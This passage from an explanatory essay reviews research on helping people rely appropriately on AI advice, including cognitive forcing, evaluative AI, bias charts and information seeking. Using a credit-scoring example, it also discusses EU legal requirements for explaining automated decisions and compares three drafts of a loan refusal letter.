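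The benefit does not always appear. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the exercise experiment, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's choice still followed wrong advice 59% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a direct critique of a person's own answer is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first.

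Cognitive forcing suits loan officers better than applicants, who have no recommendation to accept or reject. It also slows officers down. A 30-second wait on each of 120 applications adds an hour to an officer's day.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller later proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argued that a decision aid could help people rule out unlikely options, then give evidence for and against any option they want to consider, without recommending one. This approach, which he calls evaluative AI, is meant to have people rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation and keep control of which options they explore.

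Le and colleagues tested a version of this with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the option is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace and 20% of other houses do. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so a fireplace counts as evidence for a high price. If the percentages were reversed, the logarithm would be negative and a fireplace would count against a high price.

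In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about that answer. Another saw the same evidence without learning which answer it concerned. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
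|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer with evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence without the answer | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about every price | 53% | 24% |

Showing people evidence about every price made them much less likely to agree with the AI's wrong answers and slightly more likely to disagree with its right ones. They also judged their own certainty better and took no longer overall. This trade-off is worthwhile when the AI is wrong half the time. But if people reacted the same way to an AI that was right more than about 76% of the time, they would make more mistakes with this evidence than with a recommendation.

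The evidence can also be misleading, because it comes from the same model as the recommendation. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. In a smaller follow-up study, everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Kornowicz found no benefit from Miller's idea, evaluative AI, in an experiment where 375 people estimated the chance that each of four Germans earned more than the median income. Participants in the evaluative AI group had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against, and 57 of the 91 did so in every round. The group's average squared error was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without any help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences could easily be due to chance, since each person made only four estimates.

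Removing the recommendation did not stop people from relying on the AI either. When they described how they made their estimates, people without help mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics, such as age or education, while those who could open the evidence mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz notes that Miller intended the approach for higher-stakes decisions, which usually require expertise. A test with doctors or loan officers might therefore turn out differently. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a long-term research agenda that would use formal models of argument to let several systems debate the options.

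### Warning people about a biased model

A designer can also tell people directly that a model may be biased. In the hiring experiment by Kuhl and Bush, the explanations concealed the assistant's preference for one sex. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) instead showed participants an AI's bias. They asked 48 US adults to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles combined real criminal histories with varied names, faces, races and sexes. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart showing the size and direction of the AI's racial bias and the inputs that contributed to it.

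The researchers compared each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates. The average gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone and 11 with the chart. The researchers concluded that the chart had made decisions fairer, but the number of decisions also differed between the two conditions. With only four candidates of each race, one lucky guess changes a participant's accuracy for that race by 25 points. The last column shows the average gap for someone who has no racial bias and is right 60% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

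| Condition | Decisions | Average gap | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect from the differing numbers of decisions. But chance alone would produce most of the decline, so the result is weak evidence that the chart reduced bias. Overall accuracy did not change, and people agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it. They rated the system's ease of use at 65 out of 100 with the chart, compared with 76 when they decided alone.

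The study could not show whether a warning helps people catch a biased AI. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts, and balanced them so that neither gave participants useful information about a candidate. A chart that accurately described a real model might be more useful.

### Explanations that people want to read

More than a third of the people in Kornowicz's evaluative AI group left some evidence unopened. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that designers should expect this, because people seek information only when they think it will be worth having. They may expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more. Each of these expectations can be biased. An applicant might leave a scorecard unread because they overestimate how bad it will make them feel, or because they are already sure that missed payments were the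 reason for the decision.

People who believe that understanding a forecast will let them change it may also ask for too many explanations of something beyond their control. Beretta and Rinzivillo therefore want designers to consider when and why people want an explanation, instead of simply making one available. They offer this as a theory to investigate and have not tested it. Designers would also need to be careful about giving people only the explanations they want. The lender that kept its best-rated letter did that, and its applicants never learned about the postcode penalty.

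Even people who judge the value of information correctly may stop looking for it once they have advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models this mathematically. Suppose a loan officer has no idea whether an applicant will repay. Phoning the employer would make the officer's decision right 95% of the time, and the officer considers the call worthwhile if it raises their chance of being right by at least 20 percentage points. Without advice, the call raises that chance from 50% to 95%, so the officer phones. With advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time, the call would add only 15 points, so the officer accepts the advice and is right 80% of the time instead of 95%.

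The officer has not made a reasoning error, because the time saved is worth more to them than the lost accuracy. The applicant, who gains nothing from the saved time, may weigh the two differently. *Does AI Help or Harm?* recommends that evaluations of AI advice track both what information users seek and what they decide.

### How much testing each strategy has had

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted good AI advice and rejected bad advice. The interventions tested helped in seven experiments, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the results may not apply to experienced loan officers.

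Cognitive forcing has the longest record of the newer strategies. It can reduce overreliance, but not reliably. Showing people evidence for and against each option helped in one experiment but brought no improvement in another. One large experiment provides good evidence that contrastive explanations addressing a likely mistake help people learn in the short term. Bayesian teaching has helped people predict an AI's behaviour, but this doesn't mean it helps them make better decisions. Fairness explanations need a test with equal numbers of decisions, and designing explanations around people's motives for seeking information is still only a proposal.

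### What European law requires

Lenders also have to satisfy the law. A leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good, and she complained to the data protection authority. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

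The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, adds that the information must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Another Mondaq article, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, says that a description of every step in the process would not comply because it would not be concise and intelligible enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

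A lender can sometimes meet a duty to be concise without leaving anything out. The invented scorecard has only a few lines, so a lender could print all of it. If a model has hundreds of inputs, nobody could describe them all briefly. The lender could combine related inputs, for example by reporting 40 details of an applicant's payment record as one item, but this might hide an error in one of those details, and at some point the lender would still have to leave things out.

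The court also requires that people can challenge the decision. On this reading, a lender may shorten its explanation but may not leave out what the applicant would need for a challenge. Always reporting the two largest penalties would fail that requirement for the applicant with 485 points. A lender would face the same choice under Article 86 of the AI Act.

### Three versions of the refusal letter

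The lender could write to this applicant in several ways. A short contrastive letter might read:

> Your application scored 485 points and needed 500. If you had missed one payment instead of two, you would have scored 515 and we would have approved it.

The rankings in the loan story suggest that many applicants would like this letter. It is true and easy to follow, but it mentions only one of three penalties, any of which could have reversed the decision if removed. The penalty it mentions is for a missed payment, which the applicant can't undo, and the letter doesn't tell them that paying down debt could help.

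A letter that anticipates a misconception would begin with what the applicant is least likely to guess:

> You may have expected us to consider only your finances, but we also deducted 20 points for your postcode. Without that deduction, you would have scored 505 and we would have approved your application. You lost a further 60 points for missed payments and 45 for existing debt.

This version gives the applicant what they need to object to the postcode penalty or improve their score. Its emphasis depends on a guess about what applicants believe, which the lender should check by asking some of them. Someone who already suspected the postcode but thought debt was harmless would need a different opening. Because the postcode comes first, readers may also overestimate its share of the lost points.

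The lender could instead keep its usual selection rule, but state it and offer the rest:

> Your application scored 485 points and needed 500. The two largest deductions were 60 points for missed payments and 45 points for existing debt. There was one other deduction, not listed here, and without it we would have approved your application. The full scorecard is on the back of this letter.

This letter doesn't depend on guessing what the applicant believes. It also keeps the complete description separate from the shortened one, as Herman recommended. The sentence about the other deduction gives the applicant a reason to turn the page, which merely offering more information would not.

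Some applicants still won't turn the letter over, and with so few inputs the lender could just as easily name the postcode on the front. A two-sided letter makes more sense for a model with hundreds of inputs. But the back wouldn't have room for all of those either, so the lender would need a second rule for choosing which to list, and would have to state that rule too.
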